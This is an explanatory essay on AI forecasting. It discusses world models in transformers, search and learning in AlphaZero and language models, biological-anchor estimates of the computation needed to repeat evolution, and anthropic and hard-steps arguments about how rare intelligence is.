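Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a highly accurate map inside the network trained on random wandering. They could read almost every intersection from the network's internal activity. When they changed the stored position to one next to the destination, the network's next turn was usually the one that led from there to the destination. They also found a representation of the destination's direction, which they call a goal compass. When they removed it, the network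 still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant places.

The network's errors came mostly from losing track of its position on the map. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns. On long journeys of a kind rare in training, the signal for the current position became weak, and the network sometimes chose a turn that was legal only at another intersection. Strengthening the signal restored much of its performance. Beckmann and colleagues also examined 146 pairs of routes from the earlier test of continuations. The network had correctly represented both routes in every pair as ending at the same place, even in the 94 pairs that failed the test. Vafa and colleagues were right that the network was unreliable, but their tests could not distinguish an inaccurate map from errors in using an accurate one.

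An experiment on planets is harder to explain in this way. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted orbits almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best described its answers. Under Newton's law, the force depends on both masses and the distance between them. The search instead found a different, nonsensical formula for each of five samples, and some of the formulas left out distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law.

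A likely reason is that predicting an orbit doesn't require knowing about forces. Johannes Kepler described the paths of planets accurately decades before Newton explained them. Nayebi makes the general point that no theorem can show that an agent must distinguish between states its goals never test. Built-in assumptions also matter. Vafa and colleagues mention earlier work in which a network did recover Newton's law of gravity after researchers built his laws of motion into its design. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) also explains the failure in terms of such assumptions.

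These are small networks trained on one kind of data, so they are weak evidence of how well the leading language models understand physics or streets. But they do show a risk for self-improvement, which is that a system may predict the effects of familiar changes to its code very well and still be wrong about unusual ones. The largest gains may come from those unusual changes.

### Search and the number of options

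Choosing an action takes search, even with a perfect world model, and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps. With 30 options at each of 6 steps, there are 30^6, or 729 million, sequences. Checking them all at a thousand per second takes more than eight days. If a learned policy keeps only the 3 most promising options at each step, 729 sequences remain, and checking them takes less than a second.

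Using a policy to narrow the search risks discarding the best sequence. If the policy keeps the best option 95% of the time at each step, the best sequence remains after all six steps only about 74% of the time. Errors in the world model also build up. If each prediction has an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that all six are right is about 53%.

DeepMind's AlphaZero combined learning and search. Starting from the rules of each game, it learned by playing against itself, as David Silver and colleagues describe in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (2018). A neural network suggested moves and estimated who was winning, and a search used both to explore possible continuations. The search usually found better moves than the network alone would have chosen, so the program trained the network to imitate them, which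 improved the next search. AlphaZero easily won a chess match against Stockfish, the leading conventional program, while examining about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million.

Its predecessor AlphaGo Zero gained more than 2,000 Elo points from search, scoring 5,185 with it and 3,055 without it. A 400-point lead corresponds to about ten wins for each loss.

More learning can make up for much of this. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Anian Ruoss and colleagues trained a network on 10 million games to estimate the value of each move from the current position, without exploring any continuations. It reached a rating of 2895, grandmaster level, against people in fast online games, but only 2299 against other programs. Because it had no record of earlier positions, it couldn't detect upcoming repetitions, which can turn a win into a draw.

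The network still depended on search, but the search was done to produce its training data rather than during play. Stockfish generated about 15 billion move evaluations for the training data, searching for a twentieth of a second on each, which amounts to some 24 years of search on a single processor.

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones found that a program for the board game Hex trained with ten times as much computation needed only about a fifteenth as much during play to reach the same strength. Charlie Snell and colleagues found a similar tradeoff in language models in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (2024). On mathematics problems that a small model could sometimes solve, extra computation while answering could make it better than a model 14 times larger. On the hardest problems, extra training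 helped more, because repeated attempts are little use if none comes close.

### Which capacities can a system do without?

A system must generalise once there are more possible cases than it can store. To achieve goals that take many steps, it also needs a world model, at least an implicit one. It needs memory whenever what it can currently observe leaves out something that affects the right choice. This happens all the time in research, because the result of last week's experiment is rarely visible in today's code.

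Learning and search are easier to replace. The theorems apply to a finished agent however it acquired its abilities, so in principle a designer could supply everything in advance. Ruoss's network neither searched nor learned while it played chess, but it depended on earlier search by a program that was already very good at the game. If nobody has solved a problem, there are no answers to copy, so the system has to do some of the searching or learning itself.

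Real trials can also replace prediction when they are quick. Brooks's advice to consult the world suits software well, because a program can often run a changed version of itself and measure the result within seconds. The advice is much less useful when each trial is a training run that takes months.

The first improvement therefore needs the least world modeling. Making one change that raises a score is a one-step goal, so the theorems don't imply that a program that can do it has a world model. The program can try changes and keep one that works. But automated AI research involves long chains of decisions about experiments, and many of the experiments are too expensive to run, so a system has to predict their results.

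## How much computation would it take to repeat evolution?

Researchers could know which capacities a system needs without knowing how to build them. According to the argument from evolutionary algorithms, they could avoid this problem by rerunning natural selection on computers, if they had enough computing power. The amount required could be enormous, because natural selection acted on a vast number of animals over hundreds of millions of years.

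### Counting neurons

Shulman and Bostrom estimated the computation needed to repeat evolution by counting neurons. They ignored everything before nervous systems appeared, since computers run on electricity and engineers don't have to reinvent the chemistry that powers a cell. They counted neurons rather than animals because testing candidates is usually the part of an evolutionary algorithm that takes the most computation, and fully testing an animal's intelligence would mean simulating its brain as it developed, learned and acted.

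The neuron count is based mainly on insects, about 10^19 of which are alive at any time. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 100,000, there would be 10^24 insect neurons. Shulman and Bostrom multiplied this by ten to cover all other animals. Humans add little to the total, because before farming there were fewer than 10 million people, with under 10^18 neurons altogether.

The computation needed to simulate a neuron depends on the level of detail. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer, and FLOPS is the number of such operations per second. Models that treat many neurons as a single unit may need only 1 FLOPS per neuron. A very simple model of an individual neuron needs about 1,000 FLOPS, and a realistic model of its electrical behaviour needs 1.2 million. The most detailed models need up to 10,000 times more than that, or about 10^10 FLOPS.

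To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the simulation has to run a billion times faster than life. The required speed in FLOPS is

10^25 neurons × 10^9 × FLOPS per neuron.

With the most detailed models, this comes to 10^44 FLOPS, which matches Shulman and Bostrom's upper figure. With the crudest, it comes to 10^34, but Shulman and Bostrom's lower figure is 10^31, a thousand times less. Their lower figure appears to be a mistake, one that would result from subtracting the last three orders of magnitude (factors of ten) twice.

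Shulman and Bostrom concluded that even another century of progress at the existing rate would not be enough, but this holds only with the corrected figure. The fastest supercomputer of the time ran at 10^16 FLOPS, and ordinary computers had been gaining a factor of ten every 6.7 years. A century at that rate is a factor of about 10^15, which would bring the supercomputer almost exactly to the uncorrected figure of 10^31. It would still be a thousand times too slow for the corrected figure of 10^34.

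AI researchers usually describe a training run by its total FLOP rather than its speed. At 1,000 FLOPS per neuron, the simulation would run at 10^37 FLOPS for a year (about 3 × 10^7 seconds), for a total of about 3 × 10^44 FLOP.

Moravec had been more hopeful because he compared rates of growth. In an essay on the website Edge, he noted that the largest nervous systems had doubled in mass about every 15 million years, while the power of personal computers was doubling every year. He expected computers to reach humanlike power within about thirty years. But a computer that can run one brain is far too small to repeat the evolutionary search that produced the brain's design. According to *Bio Anchors*, an online summary of a later debate, Yudkowsky thought Moravec was wrong to ignore training.

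### Cotra's anchors

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, tried to predict when someone could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She derived several possible computing requirements from biology and called them anchors. Her evolution anchor covers all the computation in animal brains since the first neurons. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, set out the calculation. It assumes that 10^21 animals were alive at any time, that the average one had a brain like a nematode worm's, running at 10^4 FLOPS, and that this went on for 10^16 seconds:

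10^21 × 10^4 × 10^16 = 10^41 FLOP.

This is about 3,000 times less than the middle case above. The best-studied nematode has about 300 neurons, so Cotra's figures imply roughly a thirtieth as many neurons as Shulman and Bostrom assumed, each taking about a thirtieth as much computation to simulate. The remaining factor of three comes from the shorter period.

Cotra's lifetime anchor covers only what one human brain does from birth to age 32. At her central estimate of 10^15 FLOP per second, a billion seconds of brain activity come to 10^24 FLOP. Her median for this anchor is much higher, about 10^28 FLOP. One reason, according to a summary of her work by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, is that human inventions are often less efficient than their natural counterparts. Another is that if the requirement were very low, systems trained before 2020 would have had a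 good chance of being transformative, and they weren't.

*Open Thread 422*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports an objection from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, to how Cotra compared nature with engineering. She judged AI to be about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Schneider-Joseph thought most of these comparisons had little to do with the state of AI in 2020 and would have given a very similar answer twenty years earlier.

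Cotra's forecast of transformative AI around 2050 now looks too late to many people. Her main error was to expect algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, when the actual figure was around 200%. The evolution anchor wasn't the cause, since she gave it a weight of only 10%. She gave the lifetime anchor 5% and put most of the weight on estimates in between, for training neural networks about as powerful as a brain. Scott Alexander's retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) finds that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so removing them barely changes the result.

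### What a neuron count leaves out

Repeating evolution would also require simulating an environment for the animals. Using the forecaster Nuño Sempere's figures for the computing power this takes, Ahuja and Schmidt calculate that running the hardware for the video game Minecraft for the whole period would take about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, and running an atmospheric simulation about 4 × 10^29. Both are negligible next to Cotra's estimate of 10^41, but they are for one copy of each simulation. If each of Cotra's 10^21 animals needed its own world as complex as Minecraft, the total would be 5 × 10^48, about 50 million times her estimate. The computation needed for the environment therefore depends mostly on how many animals can share one.

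*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, by a blogger who writes as Meandering Moose, argues for simulating life down to its molecules, rather than only brains. At one operation per atom per second, this would take about 10^60 FLOP, and real molecular simulations require far more computation. But there is little reason to think that intelligence depends on simulating every atom in organs such as the liver.

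Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, based his estimate on energy instead. Physics sets a minimum on the energy needed to erase one bit of information. Erdil calculated how many erasures the sunlight reaching Earth each year could power, then reduced the number greatly because living things use far more energy than this minimum and most of the sunlight has nothing to do with evolution. He got 10^45 FLOP for a billion years. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the theoretical minimum with the efficiency of the human body and got 2 × 10^40 FLOP, close to Cotra's figure. This agreement is some reassurance about the estimated amount of brain activity, but as they acknowledge, an estimate based on energy doesn't include the computation needed to simulate an environment.

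If intelligence on Earth also depended on rare luck, an engineer might have to repeat the whole process many times, which would raise all these estimates.

### Where evolution wastes effort

An engineer would not copy natural selection exactly, because much of what it does is irrelevant to intelligence. Immune systems and parasites keep evolving against each other. Harmful mutations recur even after killing their carriers many times, because nothing records that they failed. Selection also often doesn't favor intelligence, since a bigger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, and the ability to learn is of little use to an animal that will probably be eaten soon.

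Shulman and Bostrom point out that an engineer could select for intelligence directly, with tests that become gradually harder. A test might also be much shorter than a lifetime. If it took a thousandth as long, the computation needed would fall by a factor of 1,000.

Training neural networks with backpropagation saves more computation. Adjusting a billion weights one at a time to find out how each should change would take about a billion tests. Backpropagation calculates all the changes with roughly as much computation as three tests. Natural selection is less crude than adjusting one weight at a time, because it acts on many mutations at once and sexual reproduction combines them. But each animal provides very little information for selection to act on, mainly how many offspring it leaves.

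The total savings are hard to estimate because the individual savings overlap, and some of the apparent waste may have been useful. For example, leaving out selection for sight and movement would save a great deal, unless intelligence grew out of those abilities, as Brooks suspected. No one knows how often evolution got stuck on designs that an engineer would have abandoned, either. Shulman and Bostrom thought the savings could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. In Cotra's model, better algorithms could reduce the evolution figure by at most five orders of magnitude.

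The conclusion depends on how much computation can be saved. Cutting 3 × 10^44 FLOP by 5 orders of magnitude leaves 3 × 10^39, which is still infeasible. Cutting it by 25 orders leaves 3 × 10^19, which a single graphics card running at 10^13 FLOPS could do in about five weeks. Nobody has shown that the true saving is large enough for the argument from evolutionary algorithms to work.

### How much less AI has used

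The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in July 2026 was for xAI's language model Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. Such figures are rough because companies seldom publish the details. Newer models may have used more, but even a hundredfold increase would hardly change the comparison with evolution.

| What the figure covers | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| Living things, atom by atom (Meandering Moose) | 10^60 |
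| The Earth's energy budget (Erdil) | 10^45 |
| All neurons at 1,000 FLOPS each (from Shulman and Bostrom's inputs) | 3 × 10^44 |
| Evolution anchor (Cotra) | 10^41 |
| Energy at the efficiency of the human body (Ahuja and Schmidt) | 2 × 10^40 |
| Lifetime anchor, after adjustment (Cotra) | 10^28 |
| Training of Grok 4 (Epoch AI) | 5 × 10^26 |
| One human brain from birth to age 32 | 10^24 |

Training Grok 4 took about 500 times as much computation as a brain does by age 32, but Cotra's evolution anchor, about 10^41 FLOP, is 200 trillion times larger still. Larger data centres won't close that gap. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects that by the end of 2027 a Microsoft site in Wisconsin could do over 225 such runs each month. At about 2 × 10^25 FLOP per run, the site would need nearly two trillion years to reach 10^41 FLOP.

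The computation used in training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, runs would reach 10^41 FLOP in about 20 years, but much of the growth comes from higher spending. Even if computing became a million times cheaper, the most Cotra's model allowed, scaling up a run that costs $100 million today to 10^41 FLOP would cost $20 quadrillion, well over a hundred times the world's yearly output.

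Developers have built systems that write software and prove theorems with far less computation than evolution used. One explanation is that the evolutionary figure is a loose upper bound. It counts all the computation that took place while natural selection was producing intelligence, whether or not it helped, so the amount needed could be much smaller.

On this view, recent AI supports the argument from problem difficulty, because engineers found workable designs with a search that took much less computation than evolution. The support comes from their success, and the evolutionary record adds little to it, as Shulman and Bostrom expected for anyone already confident in programmers. This support also covers only what AI systems can do so far, and they still have trouble learning from long experience as people do.

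The other explanation is that language models benefit from earlier work that the training figure leaves out. They learn from text by people whose brains had already evolved and who had learned from earlier generations. About 100 billion people have ever lived. If each had used 10^24 FLOP, all human thought so far would come to roughly 10^35 FLOP, about 200 million times the computation used to train Grok 4. That is still only a millionth of Cotra's figure for evolution, so if one part of the earlier work took most of the computation, it was the evolution of the human brain rather than what people did with it.

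### Does pretraining play the part of evolution?

Text records what brains produced but doesn't contain a plan of the brain, so a model trained on it has to develop its own method of producing something similar. Whether training on text gives the model what evolution gave people depends on what people inherit.

The genome can't contain a complete wiring diagram of the brain. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador compared the size of the genome with the number of connections in the brain. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of four kinds. Each letter carries 2 bits, so the genome holds at most 6 × 10^9 bits, or 750 megabytes. The brain has about 10^11 neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, or 10^14 connections in total. Picking out one target among 10^11 neurons takes about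 37 bits, so a full list of connections would need 3.7 × 10^15 bits. Even if the whole genome encoded wiring, it would be about 600,000 times too small.

Zador called this the genomic bottleneck. He concluded that genes must carry compact rules for growing a brain, such as which types of neuron connect to which. These rules can still provide much innate ability. For example, foals walk within hours of birth, and spiders can hunt without being taught. He thought that the standard training of artificial networks on labelled examples might as well be called "supervised evolution", since it does much of what evolution does for an animal.

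Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar comparison in a 2025 interview with Patel. He called pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, a crude but practical version of evolution that gives later training a useful starting point. Patel replied that evolution gives people a way of finding knowledge rather than the knowledge itself. Karpathy agreed that pretraining supplies a lot of facts, but he thought it also builds general procedures, including the ability to learn from examples in the context window. He wanted to remove much of the memorised knowledge and keep the procedures.

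The genomic bottleneck supports Patel's distinction. The weights of the largest openly published models take up hundreds of gigabytes, far more than a genome could hold, and much of that is information about particular things, such as French history or Python, that a newborn knows nothing about. In this respect pretraining is more like a very long education than like evolution. *Bio Anchors* describes Yudkowsky as placing AI training somewhere between evolution's blind chance and a childhood in which an intelligent mind learns as much as it can from its experience, and as expecting new methods to move it towards childhood. In orders of magnitude, the computation used to train Grok 4 is already much closer to the lifetime figure than to the evolution figure.

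A genome can be small even if its contents were hard to find. A safe's combination may have only six digits, but a thief without any clues could need a million attempts. Evolution may likewise have used an enormous amount of computation to find a few hundred megabytes of good rules. Zador's argument puts an upper bound on how much information each person inherits, but it leaves open how hard that information was to find.

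Training a system without human examples would help decide between the two explanations. AlphaZero learned chess without human games, but it had exact rules and a clear result at the end of every game. No one has built a system with broad human abilities without human examples. Until someone does, the small amount of computation needed to train language models is better evidence that copying intelligence from people takes little computation than that discovering it does.

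An AI system working on its successor can use the same text, as well as existing weights and training methods, so it doesn't have to repeat evolution's computation. These help less with abilities that people rarely put into words, such as judging which of several unpromising ideas deserves another month of work. If those abilities came mainly from evolution, text will convey them poorly, and developers will have to find another source.

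## Does our own existence show that intelligence is easy to evolve?

Both forms of the evolutionary argument assume that human intelligence was reasonably easy for evolution to produce. If it took an accident that happens on one planet in a trillion, engineers could learn very little from evolution's success here about how hard it is to find a workable design.

### Why success on one's own planet is weak evidence

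Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, compares intelligence with sonar. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would expect to live on a planet without it. Bats and dolphins have it, so sonar probably isn't that hard to evolve. We can't make the same inference about intelligence, because observers will always find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, however unlikely that was. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only places that produced observers get observed. Similarly, someone who interviewed only lottery winners would find that all of them had bought winning tickets, whatever the odds.

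In Shulman and Bostrom's terms, Non-hard Intelligence means that most planets with life produce a species like us, and Hard Intelligence means that only one in 10^1000 does.

### Two rules for reasoning about observers

How much our existence counts as evidence depends on how people should reason about being one observer among many, and philosophers disagree about this. One rule, the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), is to think of yourself as someone picked at random from a reference class, which is a chosen group of observers such as all humans or all intelligent beings. The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) is an additional rule that, other things being equal, observers should treat their own existence as a reason to favour hypotheses on which many observers exist.

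Shulman and Bostrom explain the difference with a coin toss. If a fair coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates 1,000 people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. Nobody can see into another room. You know all this, and then you learn that your room is one of the first ten.

Under SSA, heads and tails are equally likely until you learn your room number. Everyone is in one of the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1% of people are if it landed tails. Being in one of those rooms is therefore 100 times as likely on heads, which raises the probability of heads to 100/101, or about 99%.

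Under SIA, tails starts out 100 times as likely as heads, because it would create 100 times as many people. The low room number then favours heads by 100 to 1, so the final odds are even.

| Rule | Probability of heads before learning the room | After learning it is one of the first ten |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 50% | 99% |
| SIA | 1% | 50% |

The result under SSA also depends on the reference class. If the class contains only people who have learned that they are in the first ten rooms, the low room number isn't evidence about the coin, and the probability of heads stays at 50%.

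The same reasoning applies when the two hypotheses about evolution take the place of the coin. If the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, 100% of observers find that evolution produced them, whether or not intelligence is hard to evolve. Under SSA, our existence therefore doesn't favour either hypothesis. Other facts about life on Earth can still favour one. For example, if we thought it equally likely that 1% or 100% of planets like ours have animals with sonar, discovering bats would make the 100% hypothesis 100 times as likely as the 1% hypothesis.

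SIA gives a completely different answer. Non-hard Intelligence would produce about 10^1000 times as many planets with observers like us, so our existence multiplies its odds relative to Hard Intelligence by about the same factor. Almost no evidence could outweigh this. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, everything else we know makes Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion times as probable as the alternative, yet someone who accepts SIA should still be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that Hard Intelligence is false.

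SIA doesn't favour the worlds where intelligence evolves most easily, though, because it weights worlds by how many observers see what we see. Earth took about 4.5 billion years to produce a civilisation, and few civilisations would find themselves on a planet that old if intelligence usually arose quickly. We also see no aliens. If civilisations were common and spread between the stars, one might have settled Earth before humans could evolve. SIA therefore favours a world in which intelligence arises fairly reliably over several billion years but, for some reason, seldom spreads.

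Betting gives one reason to accept SIA. Suppose everyone in the coin-toss example bets a dollar on tails at even odds before learning a room number. As a group, they lose $10 if the coin lands heads and win $1,000 if it lands tails. A supporter of SSA can reply that the group wins more on tails only because more people are betting, which doesn't make tails more probable.

Many people reject SIA because of its other implications. Anyone who accepts it and thinks there is some chance, however small, that the world contains infinitely many observers like us must become certain that it does. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, mention a theory on which every planet has an astronomical number of copies on "other planes". Someone who accepts SIA would find this theory hard to dismiss, because the number of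 observers would outweigh the theory's implausibility. Shulman and Bostrom note that SIA can likewise turn a slight suspicion that we live in a computer simulation into near certainty.

Shulman calls the case from SIA "almost an a priori argument", meaning that it hardly depends on evidence, so people who accept SIA can regard the question as nearly settled without examining Earth's history. Everyone else has to search that history for facts that the selection effect hasn't distorted.

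### Carter's argument from timing

The date of our arrival is one such fact. Life on Earth took roughly 4.4 billion years to produce a civilisation, and the brightening Sun will probably make the planet uninhabitable in about 1.1 billion more. We therefore arrived about four fifths of the way through a habitable period of 5.5 billion years.

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that this is a strange coincidence. How fast a star burns its fuel has nothing to do with how fast animals evolve. Intelligence might typically take a million years to evolve, or a trillion trillion, so it would be surprising if the typical time were close to the Sun's lifetime.

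If intelligence typically took far less time to evolve than Earth had available, we should have appeared much earlier. If it typically takes far longer, most planets never produce it, and those that do must produce it before they become uninhabitable. Observers on those planets will find that evolution took about as long as their planet stays habitable, as we do on Earth. Carter concluded that intelligent life is probably very rare.

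The argument assumes that, before looking at when intelligence appeared on Earth, we have no idea even roughly how long it should take to evolve. It also assumes that nothing delayed evolution on Earth. Carter said it was hard to think of a reason why our arrival should have been greatly delayed, but geologists have since proposed several.

### The hard-steps model

Carter turned his argument into a simple model in which intelligence requires a series of steps, such as the origin of life and the origin of complex cells. A hard step is one whose expected waiting time exceeds the period for which a planet is habitable. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, Carter (2007) compares this to throwing two sixes in a row with a die. That takes 42 throws on average, so it is easy with hundreds of throws. With only a dozen, the chance is about 24%, and it counts as a hard step.

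Suppose a step has an expected waiting time of τ, much longer than the time available, *t*. The chance that it happens within that time is about *t*/τ. For two steps, multiply the two chances and divide by two, since the steps would come in the right order only half the time. For *n* steps in a fixed order, the chance of finishing by time *t* is about

*t*^*n* / (*n*! × τ₁ × τ₂ × ... × τ*ₙ*).

For example, if two steps each take 100 billion years on average, about 0.15% of planets finish both within 5.5 billion years. If one step took a trillion times longer on average, the share would be a trillion times smaller.

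But observers only ever live on the planets that finished. If *T* is the whole habitable period, the share of successful planets that had already finished by time *t* is

(*t* / *T*)^*n*.

All the waiting times cancel out, so the date at which we evolved is evidence of how many hard steps there were, but not of how hard they were.

The economist Robin Hanson illustrated this with an example, quoted by Shulman and Bostrom, in which someone has one hour to open five locks by trial and error, one after another. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, and we hear only about people who succeed. In one successful run, the times were 0.005, 0.087, 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. The two easy locks opened much faster than the rest, but the other three took similar times, even though the last is 100 times harder than the third. Even a lock that took a million years on average would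 typically take 0.2 or 0.3 hours in a successful run.

This happens because a very hard lock is about as likely to open in one minute as in any other. In the rare cases where every lock opens in time, the hard locks' opening times are, on average, spread evenly over the hour. Likewise, *n* hard steps divide the habitable period into *n* + 1 parts that are equal on average, the last of which comes after intelligence appears.

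*Is the Strong Anthropic Principle Too Weak?* objects that Carter treated the steps as independent when each can happen only after the one before. Requiring a fixed order does make success less likely, by a factor of 5,040 for seven steps. But the factor is the same at every date, so it doesn't affect when successful planets complete the steps.

The same mathematics has worked well for cancer, which can require several rare mutations. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) points out that researchers introduced the model in 1953 to explain the disease. If a cancer needs six mutations, the model implies that a person is 64 times as likely to have it by age 60 as by age 30. Cancer data have confirmed that the risk grows as a power of age, and researchers sometimes use this pattern to infer the number of mutations. However, they can compare huge numbers of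 people, including those who never develop cancer, while for intelligence we have only one planet, and we already know that intelligence evolved here.

### How many hard steps were there?

With 4.4 of 5.5 billion years gone, the share of successful planets that would have finished as early as Earth is 0.8^*n*.

| Number of hard steps | Successful planets at least as early as Earth | Average habitable time left |
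|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 2.75 billion years |
| 2 | 64% | 1.83 billion years |
| 4 | 41% | 1.1 billion years |
| 7 | 21% | 0.69 billion years |
| 14 | 4% | 0.37 billion years |
| 100 | 0.00000002% | 0.05 billion years |

Four hard steps best fit the time left in Earth's habitable period, but one or seven would not be surprising. A hundred is practically impossible, because if evolution had needed that many, we would expect to find ourselves almost at the end of that period.

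These numbers depend on how long Earth will stay habitable. Carter originally assumed that life could last as long as the Sun burns hydrogen, about 10 billion years in total, which suggested only one or two hard steps. In 2007, he assumed that about a billion years remained and estimated four to eight steps. More recent estimates of the time left range from 1.0 to 1.9 billion years. With seven hard steps and these estimates, between 8% and 24% of successful planets would produce intelligence as early as ours did.

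Carter also compared the model with the fossil record, since hard steps should be spread fairly evenly through time. He suggested six: the origin of life, photosynthetic bacteria, complex cells with a nucleus, sexual reproduction, large animals and humans. The gaps between his dates for the last five range from about 0.6 to 1.3 billion years. This fits the model, but it is weak evidence because the model allows a lot of scatter and there are many events in the history of life to choose from.

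The timing also can't reveal every kind of bad luck. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* describes "try-once" steps, at which a planet either succeeds immediately or fails for good. If only one planet in a million passes such a step, intelligence becomes a million times rarer, but it evolves on the same schedule on the planets that pass. In an example from Shulman and Bostrom, nervous systems evolve easily, but the first design to appear takes over and prevents others from evolving. If few designs can be built up into human-level intelligence, most planets will get stuck with one that can't, and we couldn't tell this from the date of our own arrival.

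### Hard steps between apes and humans

For engineers, the most important steps are probably the recent ones. Our line separated from that of chimpanzees about 6 million years ago. If there were seven hard steps and the last has only just happened, the other six should be scattered at random over the preceding 4.4 billion years. The chance that any of them falls in the past 6 million years is about

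6 × 6 million / 4.4 billion = 0.8%.

Humans are therefore very probably separated from our common ancestor with chimpanzees by at most one hard step. Ordinary natural selection must have been able to produce all the other differences between people and chimpanzees in the time available. Shulman thinks this could mean that people would have little warning of human-level AI after building AI with the abilities of a chimpanzee, or even a mouse.

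But the calculation limits only the number of hard steps, not how hard each one was. One hard step may have happened since the common ancestor, and the dates would look the same whether its expected waiting time was 10 billion years or 10^100 years.

*Computation complexity of AGI design*, an online post, suggests that human intelligence combines an easy part, which natural selection can improve, with a hard part that appeared in a chimpanzee-like ancestor by sheer luck. On this account, natural selection then quickly adapted the easy part to the hard one. If that is right, engineers can't expect to find the hard part by searching for it and will have to copy it from the brain.

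A commenter objected that the same arguments seem to apply to playing chess and recognising objects, which programs could already do. The author replied that these are narrow tasks, whereas people can find patterns and reason in an enormous range of areas. Language models are now much less narrow than chess programs, which counts against the post's more pessimistic conclusion. But they learned from human writing, so they may have copied some of the results of the lucky step without anyone repeating it.

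### How rare do the dates make us?

Carter's model assumes there were hard steps and estimates how many. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues instead chose four transitions: the origins of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and human intelligence. They used the dates of these transitions to estimate how long each should be expected to take, correcting for the fact that we could only observe a history in which intelligence evolved.

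They began by assuming almost nothing about how long each transition should take. The expected wait could be anything from a few minutes, roughly the time bacteria need to divide, to 10^19 years. They gave each factor of ten in that range the same probability, so an expected wait of 1 to 10 billion years was as likely as one of 10 to 100 billion.

Before they took the dates into account, this gave an 18% probability that intelligence had a better than 1% chance of arising during Earth's habitable lifetime. Including the dates lowered that probability to 0.03%. They concluded that intelligent life is exceptionally rare and that we may be alone in the observable universe.

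A rough calculation for a single transition shows where this result comes from. The starting range for the expected wait covers 24 factors of ten. If the transition took about a billion years, an expected wait of under 100 million years is very unlikely, which eliminates the lowest 13. Nine of the remaining 11 lie above 10 billion years, longer than Earth will be habitable. Expected waits of around a billion years fit the date slightly better, but because of the selection effect, the date doesn't rule out even the longest waits, so most of the probability ends up on waits of more than 10 billion years.

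But the result depends heavily on the upper limit. If the limit on a transition's average time were 100 billion years, only one of the three remaining factors of ten would be above 10 billion. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that their limit is arbitrary. In a version with three transitions, they would have to lower it to 40 billion years to get even a 10% probability that intelligence had a better than one-in-ten chance of evolving.

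They consider such a low limit unreasonable because some transitions may have required many separate parts to come together by chance. A protein of 300 units, for example, could fold in more than 10^285 ways, and trying them at random would take far longer than the age of the universe. Real proteins usually fold within seconds because evolution has selected ones that do. Before life began, there was no natural selection to do this. The argument is therefore most convincing for the origin of life and weaker for intelligence, which evolved under natural selection. Some researchers think language evolved gradually, as eyes did, while others think it appeared suddenly.

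Some discoveries could overturn the conclusion. If a transition happened twice independently, it can't be astronomically unlikely, and multicellular life seems to have evolved more than 40 times. Evidence that life began within 5 million years of Earth becoming habitable would also show that the origin of life isn't extremely rare. But the evolution of complex cells could still be extremely rare even if we found some from 3 billion years ago, more than a billion years earlier than the date in the model.

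Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also use the model to predict that red dwarfs will prove to be very bad places for complex life. Red dwarfs can last around a trillion years. A planet that stays habitable 100 times longer than ours is 10,000 times as likely to complete two hard steps, because the chance grows as the square of the time. If red dwarfs were about as suitable for complex life as the Sun, most civilisations should therefore live near them, yet we don't. If astronomers find that red dwarfs are that suitable, it will be strong evidence against the hard-steps model.

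### Or did evolution have to wait for the planet?

Carter saw no reason why our arrival should have been delayed. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) reply that Earth scientists can easily name one: for most of its history, Earth was uninhabitable for humans.

They concentrate on oxygen. The atmosphere had almost no oxygen until about 2.2 to 2.4 billion years ago. Judging by the highest human settlements, people need at least 53% to 59% of the present level to live somewhere permanently. Oxygen reliably reached this level only about 400 million years ago, after 91% of Earth's history had passed. Open fires need still more, about 88% of today's level, so a civilisation based on burning fuel was also impossible before then.

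Complex cells and animals also needed some oxygen, though much less. Earlier steps may have depended on other conditions, such as temperature. Some evidence suggests that the early oceans were over 70°C, about the highest temperature the first oxygen-producing bacteria could survive, although many climate models suggest much cooler oceans. On this view, each step happened reasonably soon after conditions allowed it, and humans evolved late because the conditions we need developed late.

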